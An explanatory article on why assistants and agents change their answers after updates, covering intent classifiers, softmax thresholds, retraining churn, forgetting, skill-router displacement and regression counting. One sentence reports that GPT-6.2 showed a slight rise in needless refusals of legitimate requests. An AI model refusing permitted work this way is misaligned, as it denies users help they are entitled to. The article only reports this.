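# Why conversational assistants that learn answer the same question differently, and how to add capabilities without losing users' trust

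## What it means for an assistant to learn a new intent

A conversational assistant is a program that answers or carries out requests made in everyday language, typed or spoken. Companies use assistants to serve customers and help their own staff, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT serve the public. Most of these systems keep changing after release, as developers add abilities, providers replace the underlying models, and some assistants store information about their users. As a result, an assistant can answer the same question differently over time.

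In an invented example, a factory worker types "I can't get into my account" to a help desk assistant on Monday. The assistant sends her a link for choosing a new password, which is the right answer because she has forgotten the old one. On Wednesday the developers add a procedure for accounts that the security team has locked. On Thursday she has forgotten her password again and types the same sentence, but this time the assistant opens a ticket with the security team and tells her to wait. Nobody changed the password procedure, but the assistant now matches her sentence to the new procedure instead.

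On Wednesday the developers added an intent, which is a purpose that the system can recognise in a request and act on. IBM's 2023 documentation for the classic version of Watson Assistant describes intents as "purposes or goals" that a customer's input expresses. The purpose belongs to the user, so the term "intention", which some writers use, can mislead readers into thinking that the assistant wants something. An assistant that gains the intent "unlock account" gains a category for sorting sentences and a procedure attached to that category.

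### The path of a request

In an assistant built on intents, whatever the user says or types in one turn is called an utterance. A classifier, a statistical model that sorts text into categories, gives each intent a confidence score for how well the utterance fits. Developers train the classifier on example sentences, and IBM asks for at least five per intent. *Intents in Bot Builder*, a guide from the customer-service software maker NICE, describes the usual rule, in which the assistant picks the intent with the highest score if that score clears a threshold and otherwise gives a default response. The chosen intent starts its procedure, which may ask further questions or look something up, and ends in a reply.

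On Monday, "reset password" might have scored 0.71, with no other intent close. On Thursday, "unlock account" might have scored 0.76. IBM's classifier scores each intent independently, so "reset password" could still score 0.71 but rank second (classifiers that divide a fixed total among the intents work differently). The assistant might instead have asked the worker to choose, because IBM lets it list the leading options when the top score is above 0.2 and the runners-up are close. She would then have seen an unfamiliar question but still reached her password link.

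A language-model agent, which generates text and can also run software tools, sorts requests using different components. The model receives a prompt containing a system prompt, which is text the developer or provider places before the conversation, any stored memories of the user, and the user's own words. The prompt may also list skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for the Claude models, only each skill's name and description are in the system prompt from the start, taking up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the text of a PDF file. The model matches the request to the description of a PDF skill, runs a command that opens the skill's instructions, and follows them. It doesn't open the skill's guide to filling in forms, since the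 request involves no form. The model may make further tool calls before it replies.

A router is the part of a system that decides which intent, skill, tool or model handles a request. At the help desk, the classifier and its threshold route requests. In Anthropic's design, the language model does so by reading descriptions. ChatGPT has had a router at a higher level, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed and cues such as "think hard about this". The older and newer designs are also merging. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes how developers using Amazon's service for building assistants can have language models classify requests within a fixed list of intents. It advises them to keep stray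 words such as "Test" out of intent names because these words can confuse the model.

Agents need routers because skill libraries outgrow what a model can read for each request. The library in *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) holds 21.2 million tokens. But a router that sees only names and descriptions can run into the Thursday problem. *Skill++* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has a skill for writing AI papers, a user installs one for biology papers with the same name and description, and the router starts picking the biology skill for AI papers. In that paper's main experiment, the library grew from 27 to 731 skills. Of 115 requests that the router had handled correctly when their skills first became available, 62 failed at the end, although neither the router nor the old skills had changed. An ordinary library might lose far fewer, because each test request needed three to five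 skills at once and the researchers deliberately added skills that resembled the old ones.

### How an assistant changes after release

Developers add intents, and users don't know about them unless someone tells them. Users can add skills themselves, and Anthropic's rules for sharing skills differ by product. On claude.ai, a custom skill belongs to one user, and administrators cannot manage it centrally. A skill uploaded through the API is available to every member of the workspace, so one person's upload can change which skills the assistant considers for a colleague's requests.

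When an assistant retrains on user data, it is harder to tell who changed it. When a developer corrects a misclassified sentence in IBM's test pane, the system retrains automatically. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router continuously on signals from use, including when people switched models by hand. Users therefore changed the routing collectively, but there was no release date to mark the change, and no individual user could observe it. After complaints that the routing was opaque, OpenAI let people hover over a button to see which model had produced an answer, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported. This shows which model handled a request, but not whether the same request would have gone to a different one a week earlier.

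Stored memories come from the user's own conversations, but the provider sets the rules for saving them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log of changes to ChatGPT, records an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that adjusted when the model saves memories. According to Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows*, ChatGPT now shows some of the saved memories and past chats behind a personalised answer, and users can correct or delete outdated items. Because ChatGPT shows only some of them, users cannot rule out that memories or chats they can't see affected the answer.

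Editing the system prompt lets a provider or developer change an assistant's behaviour in an afternoon, without retraining. In May 2025 OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system instructions to help ensure that requests for images called the image tool. For a user, this changes how a request is routed, much as in the help desk example. Users could learn of the change by reading the log, but they might not learn of it from the chat window.

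The provider can also update the underlying model or service, with or without changing its name. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it. A silent update is an unannounced change to a model or service that keeps its name, and it can be accidental. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and mistakenly did the same at a third, "Extended", which people choose for more thorough reasoning. The company restored that setting on 4 February and explained the error in its log.

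Updates also reach users unevenly. OpenAI began gradually releasing GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 November 2026 and left GPT-6 in the menu, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). Two colleagues comparing answers that week may well have been using different models.

AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*, a reference page for programmers, states that the confidence score is relative and may change as Amazon improves the service. If a business builds its assistant on that service and its own code compares the score with a fixed number, the assistant could start behaving differently even though the business's developers changed nothing.

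### Four reasons for a different answer

An assistant can answer the same prompt differently without having changed, because language models usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw. This variation can affect where a request is routed as well as how the reply is worded, and *Skill++* includes the router's randomness in its definition of success. OpenAI also accounted for this variation in one evaluation of its o3-pro model, counting a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts.

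Assistants also answer the same question differently because the context differs. In a banking example from AWS, a customer asks for a balance and the classifier gives two intents nearly equal scores, 0.75 and 0.72. The assistant asks a customer with several accounts which one they mean, but gives a customer with a single account the balance right away. Both responses are sensible, even though the words and the software are the same. Memories and earlier turns of a conversation affect a language-model agent's answers in the same way, and their effect is easy to mistake for a change in the model.

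Then there are changes to the system itself, such as the intent that arrived on Wednesday.

Finally, the answer may differ because the world has changed. AWS resolves phrases like "next Tuesday" against the date of the request, so the same words should give a different date a week later. Sometimes an answer should change but doesn't. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) discusses MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN's builders had finished, and the program replied "unrecognized response" to the name of any new bacterium.

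An answer can change for several of these reasons at once, and the remedy depends on which ones apply. For example, if an answer changed because a date has passed, that is no reason to roll back an update.

It also matters whether an answer changes in wording or in substance. A change of substance alters what the user would believe or do next. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases at the end of replies, which for most people is a harmless change of wording. But the distinction depends on how the reply is used. A program that searches the reply for a fixed phrase can break on a rewording that no human reader would mind.

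A change of substance can be a regression, where the system handled a request correctly before an update and wrongly after it, or a gain, where the reverse happened. The wording of the request is not enough to tell which has occurred. In the help-desk case, Thursday's reply is a regression for the worker who forgot her password. The same reply to the same sentence is a gain for a colleague whose account the security team has locked, because on Monday he would have got a useless password link. Anyone who checks old requests after an update therefore needs a record of what each person wanted as well as what they typed.

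### Brittleness

McCarthy called the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules, "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually did not detect their own limits. When a user told the expert system MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used the same word for software that fails on problems its builders did not foresee, and proposed a vast store of everyday knowledge to fix this.

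By 2018 the term was being applied to voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, where it covered more ordinary failures: the device does not understand the phrasing, mistakes the intent, finds no answer when one exists, or gives a correct answer with too little detail. In an experiment with IBM's Watson that year, researchers tried to reduce such failures by choosing better training sentences.

Later assistants still had these failures. Doran and Dahl (2024), in *It's Not Under the Lamppost*, collected 845 test questions, most from volunteers in online workshops. One assistant, asked whether it was Monday or Tuesday, replied that it was 2:50 p.m. On questions that tested grammar and reasoning, the conventional assistants gave about as many wrong answers as correct ones, while ChatGPT and Google's Bard/Gemini had nearly twice the share of correct answers. The volunteers chose questions to find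 weak spots, so these figures are weak evidence of everyday error rates.

An assistant that learns can be brittle in two ways. It can fail on requests that differ little from ones it handles, and it can fail after a small change to the system. The factory worker ran into the second problem, since her wording had not changed.

### Why an operator needs predictability

People adapt to brittle systems. Doran and Dahl suggest that assistants have in effect trained their users to ask only for what is likely to work, such as tomorrow's weather. Those users have built a mental model, a working idea of what the system can do and when to rely on it. This mental model can be wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that when GPT-5 appeared, many users thought it was a single AI model and did not know that a router was choosing among several. An accurate mental model can help people use a limited tool well. McCarthy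 thought MYCIN did reasonably well provided that the doctor had common sense and understood the program's limitations.

This matters most to an operator, a person who relies on the assistant to do a job, such as a factory worker or a support agent. Suppose an operator regularly makes 100 kinds of request and the assistant gets 80 of them right. After some months she knows which 20 fail and looks those up in a manual, so she acts on no wrong answers. An update then raises the score to 90. Of the ten remaining failures, six are old and four are among the requests she had stopped checking. The assistant is more accurate overall, but she now acts on four wrong answers instead of none. She also keeps looking up 14 answers that the assistant would now get right, because nobody has told her about them. She can protect herself by checking everything again, but then she loses the time the assistant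 was saving her.

Published scores seldom show whether an update makes an assistant fail at requests it used to handle. OpenAI's internal tests, as reported by Mynavi News, found that GPT-6.2 followed 78.1% of complex instructions, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. On a test of 1,000 instructions, that would raise the number followed from 625 to 781. The new model could have gained 156 and lost none, or gained all 375 that the old one failed and lost 219 that it used to follow, because the net gain is 156 in both cases. The actual loss is presumably well below 219, but it can't be worked out from the two percentages. A higher score on one measure can also accompany a decline on another. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* noted a slight rise in needless refusals of legitimate requests when testers gave GPT-6.2 difficult prompts.

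The average score is still useful for someone who asks a chatbot a different question every day, because they have little to unlearn and benefit immediately when the score improves. An operator asks many of the same questions every shift, so the useful figure for her is how many of yesterday's good answers are still good today.

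## Why adding one intent can change the answer to an old question

An assistant picks an intent by comparing it with the others, so a new intent can change the result for a sentence that has nothing to do with it. The effect is easiest to see in a classifier whose confidence scores must add up to 1. Such a classifier first computes a raw score for each intent, which can be any number, and then converts the raw scores with a formula called the softmax:

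pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the raw score of intent i, pᵢ is its confidence score, n is the number of intents, and exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s.

Suppose a worker types "I need a new password", and the raw scores are 2.0 for "reset password", 1.0 for "unlock account" and 0.2 for "other". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.22, which sum to 11.33, so the confidence score for "reset password" is 7.39 / 11.33 = 0.65. The assistant answers only if the top confidence score is at least 0.6, so the worker gets her link.

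The developers then add an intent called "change email password". The raw score of "reset password" stays at 2.0. If the new intent's raw score for her sentence is 1.8, it adds 6.05 to the sum and "reset password" falls to 0.43. That is still the highest score but is below the threshold, so the assistant asks her what she means. If the new intent's raw score is 3.0, it gets 0.64 and the assistant starts the email procedure.

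| Intent | Raw score | Before the addition | New intent at 1.8 | New intent at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset password | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Unlock account | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Change email password | 1.8 or 3.0 | – | 0.35 | 0.64 |

A threshold of 0.6 is realistic. LivePerson's *Model performance*, a guide to its customer-service software, gives the same figure and says any message scoring below it gets the intent "Undefined".

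The original answer was only just above the threshold, so any new intent with a raw score above about −0.01 would have pushed "reset password" below it, even one that fit the sentence worse than "other" does. The assistant acts on the new intent only when its raw score reaches about 2.83, and between those two scores it starts neither procedure. *Intent confidence level changed from high to low*, a help page from the chatbot maker Tilde, warns of this outcome when two intents have very similar examples. A clearer request is less affected. If "reset password" had a raw score of 5.0, adding the new intent at 1.8 would lower its confidence only from 0.97 to 0.94.

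The softmax cannot change how the old intents rank against each other. "Reset password" is about 2.7 times as probable as "unlock account" in every column of the table, because their ratio depends only on their own raw scores. If adding an intent moves an identical request from one old intent to another, the raw scores must have changed.

Some assistants don't divide a fixed total among their intents. A forum reply to s8ttschm's *NLU confidence score actually probability distribution?* confirms that scores from Rasa, which makes software for building assistants, should sum to 1. Scores from LUIS, a since-retired Microsoft service, did not sum to 1, and an article in MSDN Magazine (2018) rescaled them before analysing them. When scores are independent, as in the help desk example, a new intent has to score higher than the old one, or close to it, to change the answer. But a new intent in LUIS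 also changed the training material for the old ones, because the service by default trained each intent against a random sample of the other intents' examples, according to Microsoft's *Train and test your LUIS app*.

### What retraining adds

The raw score of 2.0 stays fixed only if developers can add the new intent without retraining the rest of the model. Retraining a neural network changes the raw scores too, because the network uses adjustable weights shared by all intents to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Training on examples of "change email password" adjusts these weights to separate email from other password problems, which also shifts the raw scores of unrelated sentences. Tilde tells its customers that adding or deleting an intent affects all the others, and recommends writing more examples for any intent that the assistant stops recognising.

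Some answers would change even if developers retrained on the same data. Training usually starts from partly random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed controls both. Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022), in *Reducing Model Churn*, trained a small model for the kind of task Google Assistant does ten times, changing only the seed. One version treated a question about needing snow tires in the Sierra Nevada as a request for the weather, and another as a question about road conditions. Across four public datasets, all ten versions gave the same output for only 74% to 80% of test utterances. On one dataset, the average version was right 80.7% of the time, but all ten were right on only 70.3% of utterances. The test was strict because the output had to match in details such as place and time as well as intent.

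Hidey and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well but disagree on individual sentences. They disagree more on some sentences than on others. Datta, Nandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 50 classifiers at Amazon Alexa to sort utterances by subject. All 50 gave "funny joke" the same label. "Start house cleanup", a command for smart-home devices, got seven different labels, and only six classifiers chose the correct one. Overall accuracy hardly varied between classifiers, averaging 90.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

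How often versions agree also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained one model with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. Pairs of versions agreed on 98% of judgements about the tone of film reviews, but on only 68% of questions about the likelier cause or effect of an event. All three studies used models that are small by current standards, so their percentages may not carry over to large language models.

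Microsoft told LUIS developers that two closely scored intents might swap rank after retraining, and suggested a gap of 15% between their scores as a rule of thumb. A developer who sees a changed answer after adding an intent therefore can't assume that the new intent caused it. Retraining several times without the intent would show how many answers change anyway.

### Forgetting old abilities

Developers risk a larger loss if they continue training on the new examples alone. That training doesn't penalise mistakes on old requests, so it can overwrite parameters that the old abilities depended on. The result is catastrophic forgetting, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes as a sharp decline on earlier tasks after an update on later ones.

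Psychologists studying neural networks described catastrophic forgetting around 1990. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, note that it arises when developers have little or no access to the old training data. A company that has kept its example sentences can avoid the drop in average accuracy by training on old and new ones together. But some requests still flip from right to wrong, as about 3% did when the researchers added intents this way.

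Both problems stem from what researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma, the conflict between keeping old abilities (stability) and gaining new ones (plasticity). Developers can preserve every old ability by freezing all the parameters, but then the model learns nothing, and letting all of them change freely puts the old abilities at risk. Adam (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, found it difficult to keep a single model consistent with its own earlier predictions even within one training run.

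A given amount of new learning does not cause a fixed amount of forgetting. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) reviews studies of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. LoRA caused little forgetting when researchers used it to teach code and mathematics, but it harmed question answering when they used it to insert facts. According to the review, much of the forgetting researchers measure may be lost access rather than lost knowledge, in which case a different prompt might recover some abilities that appear to have gone.

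### A frozen router and a longer list

An agent can lose access to an old skill without being retrained. In Anthropic's design, adding a skill puts its name and description in the system prompt without changing the language model's parameters.

A language model also applies a softmax to raw scores for possible next words, but it computes those scores from the whole prompt. A new skill description can therefore change the old skills' raw scores and even their ranking, which could not happen in the password example.

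*Skill++* distinguishes two kinds of displacement, which together caused 87.5% of routing errors in its growing library. In substitution, the router picks a similar new skill instead of the right one, as with the biology and AI papers. In crowding, new skills take up the router's limited places. Suppose a router can choose only five skills and a request needs four. If two new lookalikes are chosen, only three places remain for the four needed skills.

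Similarity between intents causes many of these errors. In one experiment from *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a model chose correctly every time from 20 distinct skills. When the set still had 20 skills but included competitors with similar descriptions, accuracy fell by between 18% and 30%.

The agent may also load no skill. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents ten tasks and the skills needed for them. The agents loaded 73.5% of the needed skills when no others were installed, but only 18.6% when 1,000 irrelevant skills were. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant names, descriptions and file locations with blank placeholders of about the same length, the agents loaded 63.9%, so the list's content caused more of the drop than its length. In a larger set of tasks, the same models identified far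 more of the needed skills when choosing skills was their only job.

A skill's description can change an agent's answer even when the agent never opens the skill. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) asked an agent for an average customs-duty rate. Without skills, it correctly answered 37.708%. With any of three skill libraries installed, it answered 38.757% without opening any skills. The researchers traced the shift to the words "revised" and "customs" in two descriptions. They ran each condition only once, but chance is a less likely explanation because the error was identical under all three libraries. In their wider results, unopened descriptions helped more often than they harmed.

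The stability–plasticity dilemma therefore reappears in how people word descriptions. With a narrow description, a new skill takes few requests from older skills but may rarely be chosen. A broad one makes it easier to select and draws requests away from the others. *Skill++* expresses the trade-off as a weighted average:

overall success = ω × success on old requests + (1 − ω) × success on new requests

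Suppose ω, the share of requests that do not need the new skill, is 95%. A broader description that raises success on the new skill's requests from 60% to 90% adds 1.5 percentage points to overall success. If it also lowers success on the old requests by two points, that subtracts 1.9 points, and the library's overall success rate falls by 0.4 points.

### Counting gains and regressions

To compare two versions of an assistant, evaluators can run both on the same N requests. Let K be the number that both versions handle correctly, R the number of regressions and G the number of gains. The old version is right on K + R requests and the new one on K + G, so K cancels:

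change in accuracy = (K + G)/N − (K + R)/N = (G − R)/N

Suppose accuracy on 10,000 requests rises from 90% to 92%, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 regressions | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 gains | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The rise of two percentage points is (500 − 300) / 10,000.

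Tank and Nama use this identity to compare skill libraries. With one agent and 94 questions about US Treasury documents, three libraries produced 10, 11 and 12 gains but also 2, 4 and 7 regressions, respectively, so the library with the fewest gains had the best net result.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is K / (K + R) = 8,700 / 9,000, or 0.967. Schumann and colleagues use the negative flip rate, R / N, which is 3% in this case. The two measures are related:

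compatibility score = 1 − (negative flip rate / old accuracy)

The negative flip rate is a share of all requests, so it can make the loss look small when the old version was weak. If the old version was right on only 30% of requests, a rate of 3% would mean that users lost a tenth of the answers that used to work.

These figures all depend on what counts as correct. When the new password intent scored 1.8, the assistant asked a question instead of sending the link. Evaluators who accept only a direct answer would count that as a regression, but those who follow the conversation to its end might count it as a success.

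### Compatibility for one user and for everyone

Bansal and colleagues define compatible updates in terms of what a user has come to trust. They write h₁ for the old model, h₂ for the new one and x for an input. A(x, u) means that u is an appropriate action for x, and m(x) means that the user trusts the model on x. An update is locally compatible with that user's mental model if:

for every x, if m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)), then A(x, h₂(x))

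Wherever she trusted the old model and it was right, the new model must be right too, though its answer can differ as long as it is appropriate. For the factory worker, x has to include what she wanted as well as what she typed.

An update is globally compatible if the condition holds without reference to trust:

for every x, if A(x, h₁(x)), then A(x, h₂(x))

A globally compatible update is locally compatible for every user, but an update can be locally compatible for one user without being globally compatible. If an operator always checks the assistant's answers about overtime, a regression in those answers doesn't break local compatibility for her, although it may for a colleague who acts on them without checking. The global definition is more practical for a provider with many customers, who can't easily track each person's mental model. It is also very strict, since a single regression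 violates it. A compatibility score of 1 shows only that the update caused no regressions in the test set.

In the researchers' example, a doctor has learned to trust a system's predictions about whether elderly patients will return to hospital. An update then raises the system's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors on those patients. Ordinary training doesn't prevent such updates because it rewards correct answers regardless of which ones the previous version got right. The researchers therefore propose adding a penalty for new errors.

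The compatibility score can also give a rough idea of one person's risk. Suppose the old version reliably answered 20 of an operator's questions, and each independently has a 0.967 chance of still being answered reliably after the update. The chance that all 20 are is 0.967²⁰, or about 0.51, so there is about a 49% chance that the operator loses at least one reliable answer.

That calculation assumes that questions break independently, which is probably its weakest assumption. Datta and colleagues found that unstable predictions were clustered in particular kinds of data. Their experiment varied only the randomness of training, but the errors caused by a new intent could plausibly cluster too, among requests that resemble it. Suppose one operator in six works in an area where each question has a 20% chance of breaking, and the others lose nothing. The average loss is still about 3.3%, but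 only about 16% of operators now have a broken question, and those in the affected area lose four of their 20 on average. The compatibility score therefore doesn't show whether many people have a small problem or a few have a serious one.

The theory doesn't predict how often this happens in practice. The raw scores, the 300 regressions and the one operator in six are invented, and real values depend on how close requests are to the threshold and how much a new intent resembles an old one. They also depend on how often people make each request, because 300 regressions among rare sentences may affect less traffic than one on a sentence that hundreds of workers type every morning. When Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers on much more data, compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, even though performance rose in every case. Those classifiers predicted reoffending, credit risk and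 deaths in hospital, so the figures are a poor guide to assistants.

The formulas also don't measure whether users notice. A worker who gets an unexpected question will see that something has changed, but one who gets a plausible wrong answer may not. She might rephrase her request and forget about it, or stop using the assistant for that task. Only studies with people can show how users react. In an experiment by the same researchers, a more accurate but incompatible update made people's results worse.

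## Experiments that add intents or skills and recheck old requests

We can tell from how confidence scores are calculated that a new intent can change an old answer, but not how often it will. To measure how often, researchers give an assistant a fixed list of requests, add an intent or skill to the assistant, and then give it the same list again.

### More training sentences

The 2018 experiment with IBM's Watson was a small version of this. The experimenter wrote 20 test utterances, then gave Watson 38 training sentences in steps and recorded its confidence on the test utterances as the training set grew. Some training sentences asked what to bring to a class ("Is it okay if I bring my glue stick"), while others were party questions about films and jokes. This mixture did not reliably raise Watson's confidence. The experimenter then scored each sentence by how well it fitted the rest in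 grammar, sentence type and main subject, discarded 26, and started again with the remaining 12. Confidence then rose steadily, and the number of sentences accounted for 93% of its variation.

Choosing examples well therefore seemed to matter more than having many. But the experiment covered at most two intents and measured confidence, which can also rise when an answer is wrong. Its main results were averages over the 20 utterances, so gains on some could hide a loss on another.

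In *When More Data Hurts*, Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues (2022) tested how well a system learns a new intent as the rest of its training data grows. They gave a classifier 30 examples of one intent, such as playing the radio, and added examples of other intents until the training set had grown from 750 sentences to 18,000. At each size they trained the classifier from scratch on all the data, as companies commonly do. Accuracy across all intents rose, but accuracy on the intent with 30 examples generally fell. They also tested a calendar assistant that turns requests into small programs, this time adding a new function such as FindManager, which looks up someone's boss. With 100 examples of the new function in a training set of up to 120,000, the results were more uneven, and accuracy on some functions alternately rose and fell as the set grew.

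The 30 examples are a smaller share of 18,000 than of 750, but that doesn't fully explain the decline. Copying them many times over to restore their share often helped, as did a training method that concentrates on whichever group of examples the model handles worst, but neither reliably stopped the decline.

The researchers found a further cause, which they call source signal dilution. Most symbols have a few trigger words that give them away, and the strength of that signal can be written as a fraction:

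signal strength = training sentences with a trigger word that belong to the symbol / all training sentences with a trigger word

In a small training set, every sentence containing "boss", "manager" or "supervisor" might need FindManager, so the link between those words and the function has a strength of 1. In the researchers' illustration, adding sentences such as "Add my manager's wife", which need a different function, lowers the strength to 0.6, even though the FindManager examples haven't changed.

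To test whether dilution caused the decline, they replaced the diluting sentences with others that contained no trigger words, keeping the training set the same size wherever they had enough data. The decline often shrank, and for several symbols accuracy now rose as the data grew. But accuracy fell, sometimes by a wide margin, on test sentences from other intents that contained a trigger word. A developer who removes old examples to make room for a new intent may therefore find that the assistant no longer answers some old requests correctly.

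The experiment measured harm to new symbols, but we can calculate the same fraction for an established one. Suppose the help desk has 40 training sentences containing "password", all for "reset password". If the developers add 25 more for "change email password", the word's signal strength for the old intent drops from 1 to 40/65, or 0.62. A classifier that uses the rest of the sentence could still tell the two intents apart, but the models in this study, which were small by current standards, relied heavily on single words.

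### Solved tasks that skills break

Language-model agents might be less fragile because they can read a whole sentence in context. Tank and Nama tested three agents, running on MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 486 office tasks: 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits. Each agent did every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. The libraries held between 3 and 23 skills. Automated tools had written them from records of the agents' own failures on the same benchmarks, which should have made gains more likely.

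| | Gains | Regressions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury questions | 122 | 81 | 41 |
| Spreadsheet edits | 431 | 243 | 188 |
| Total | 553 | 324 | 229 |

Regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. All 18 combinations of agent, library and task type had regressions, ranging from 2 to 41 each. With one library, the MiniMax agent gained 45 spreadsheet tasks but lost 41, so its success rate rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

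Some of these changes would have happened without any skills. If an unchanged agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, running it twice on all of them would produce about 25 regressions and 25 gains. Because Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, their counts mix this run-to-run variation with the effect of the skills. The three libraries also share one baseline run per agent, so a single lucky success in that run can be counted as three regressions, one for each library.

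This problem affects the net gains less, because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel. Even so, only three of the 18 net gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. All three came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where the libraries added 43 to 47 solved tasks out of 392. The researchers did not separately test how many regressions exceeded chance.

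They read the records of the regressions to see what had gone wrong, and they describe three mechanisms. The most common among the Treasury questions was grounding displacement, which accounted for 59 of 81 regressions. In these cases, a skill's procedure led the agent to misread material that it had read correctly on its own. One question asked how much public-works spending had differed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent found 549 for 1934 and 407 for 1946, and correctly answered 142. With a library installed, it opened two skills and followed their directions to a different figure for 1934, 949. It subtracted correctly again, but the wrong figure gave it an answer of 542.

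Verification displacement occurs when following a procedure keeps an agent from making a check on its answer that it would otherwise have made. It appeared in only three of the 81 regressions, each time together with a grounding error. The two are hard to tell apart. Asked for the absolute percentage change in a fund's assets, one agent correctly answered 4.815 without skills but answered −4.816 with them. The researchers classified this as a grounding error, although a final check would probably have caught the wrong sign.

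Skill-description osmosis, in which a skill changes the answer without being opened, as in the customs-duty question, accounted for 14 of the 81. In one example, the agent had to extract the "number of the last day" from a column of dates in a spreadsheet. Without skills, it wrote 10, for 10 January. With any of the three libraries installed, it wrote 45301, the serial number Excel uses to store that date. It had started reasoning about serial numbers and number formats, and one of the skill descriptions was about number formats.

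As in the customs-duty case, the agent gave the same answer with all three libraries, so separate accidents are unlikely. But the results would look the same if 45301 was the agent's usual answer and the run without skills was the exception. Repeating the run without skills a few times would distinguish the two explanations.

A single researcher assigned all the causes, and those for spreadsheets are much less certain. Of the 243 spreadsheet regressions, 70 were classed as osmosis, 46 came after the agent opened a skill, and 95 had no clear cause. The other 32 were grading errors. In one, the agent replaced an older kind of formula with a newer one that gave the same correct values in Excel, but the grading program could not calculate it and marked the cells as empty.

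### A library that keeps growing

Those agents received their libraries all at once, whereas real libraries grow over time. The main experiment in *Skill++* imitates that growth. The researchers released 198 programming requests in ten groups, together with the skills they needed. In each later session, they also added up to two lookalikes for every needed skill already in the library. For example, a skill for drawing charts with the matplotlib software package gained several lookalikes with nearly the same name. Before adding a lookalike, the researchers had a language model check that it could not do the original's job. By the end, 679 of the library's 731 skills were lookalikes.

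The router, Claude Haiku 4.5, shortlisted ten skills for each request and then ranked them. A request counted as a success only if the top five included every skill it needed. The success rate fell from 92.5% at the first checkpoint to 36.4% at the last.

Those two percentages describe different sets of requests, because the list had grown from 40 to 198. The earlier comparison is fairer because it follows each request from the moment its skills became available. In that comparison, 62 of 115 successes later failed, leaving 53. Since 36.4% of 198 is 72, another 19 requests must have gone from wrong to right. The compatibility score is 53/115, or 0.46.

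Requests that need only one skill would probably fare better, since at the last checkpoint the router still picked, on average, 69.7% of the skills each request needed. The choice of which skills to add mattered even more. When the researchers added 679 random skills instead of lookalikes, the final success rate was 84.3%, so the larger library lowered success somewhat, but the similarity between skills lowered it far more.

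The errors at the end support this. Across all requests, the router missed 200 needed skills. It selected a lookalike instead of 92 of them, and in 38 of these cases the two skills had the same name. Another 83 were crowded out, often by a general-purpose skill such as "python-best-practices", which looks relevant to almost any programming request and takes up one of the five places.

A stronger router's success rate falls less as the library grows. With the same library and descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded on 76.8% of requests at the last checkpoint, about twice the rate of Claude Haiku 4.5.

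### Rewriting the newcomer's description

The remedy in *Skill++* edits only the name and description of each new skill, once, when the skill is added. It leaves the router and the old skills unchanged. A program finds the older skill with the most similar name and description. A language model then reads passages from both skills' instructions and writes a new description that begins with how the new skill differs. The description may include only claims that the new skill's instructions support. This rule addresses a common problem. When the researchers audited 85 of the added skills that the router had selected, they found 18 whose descriptions overstated what the skills contained.

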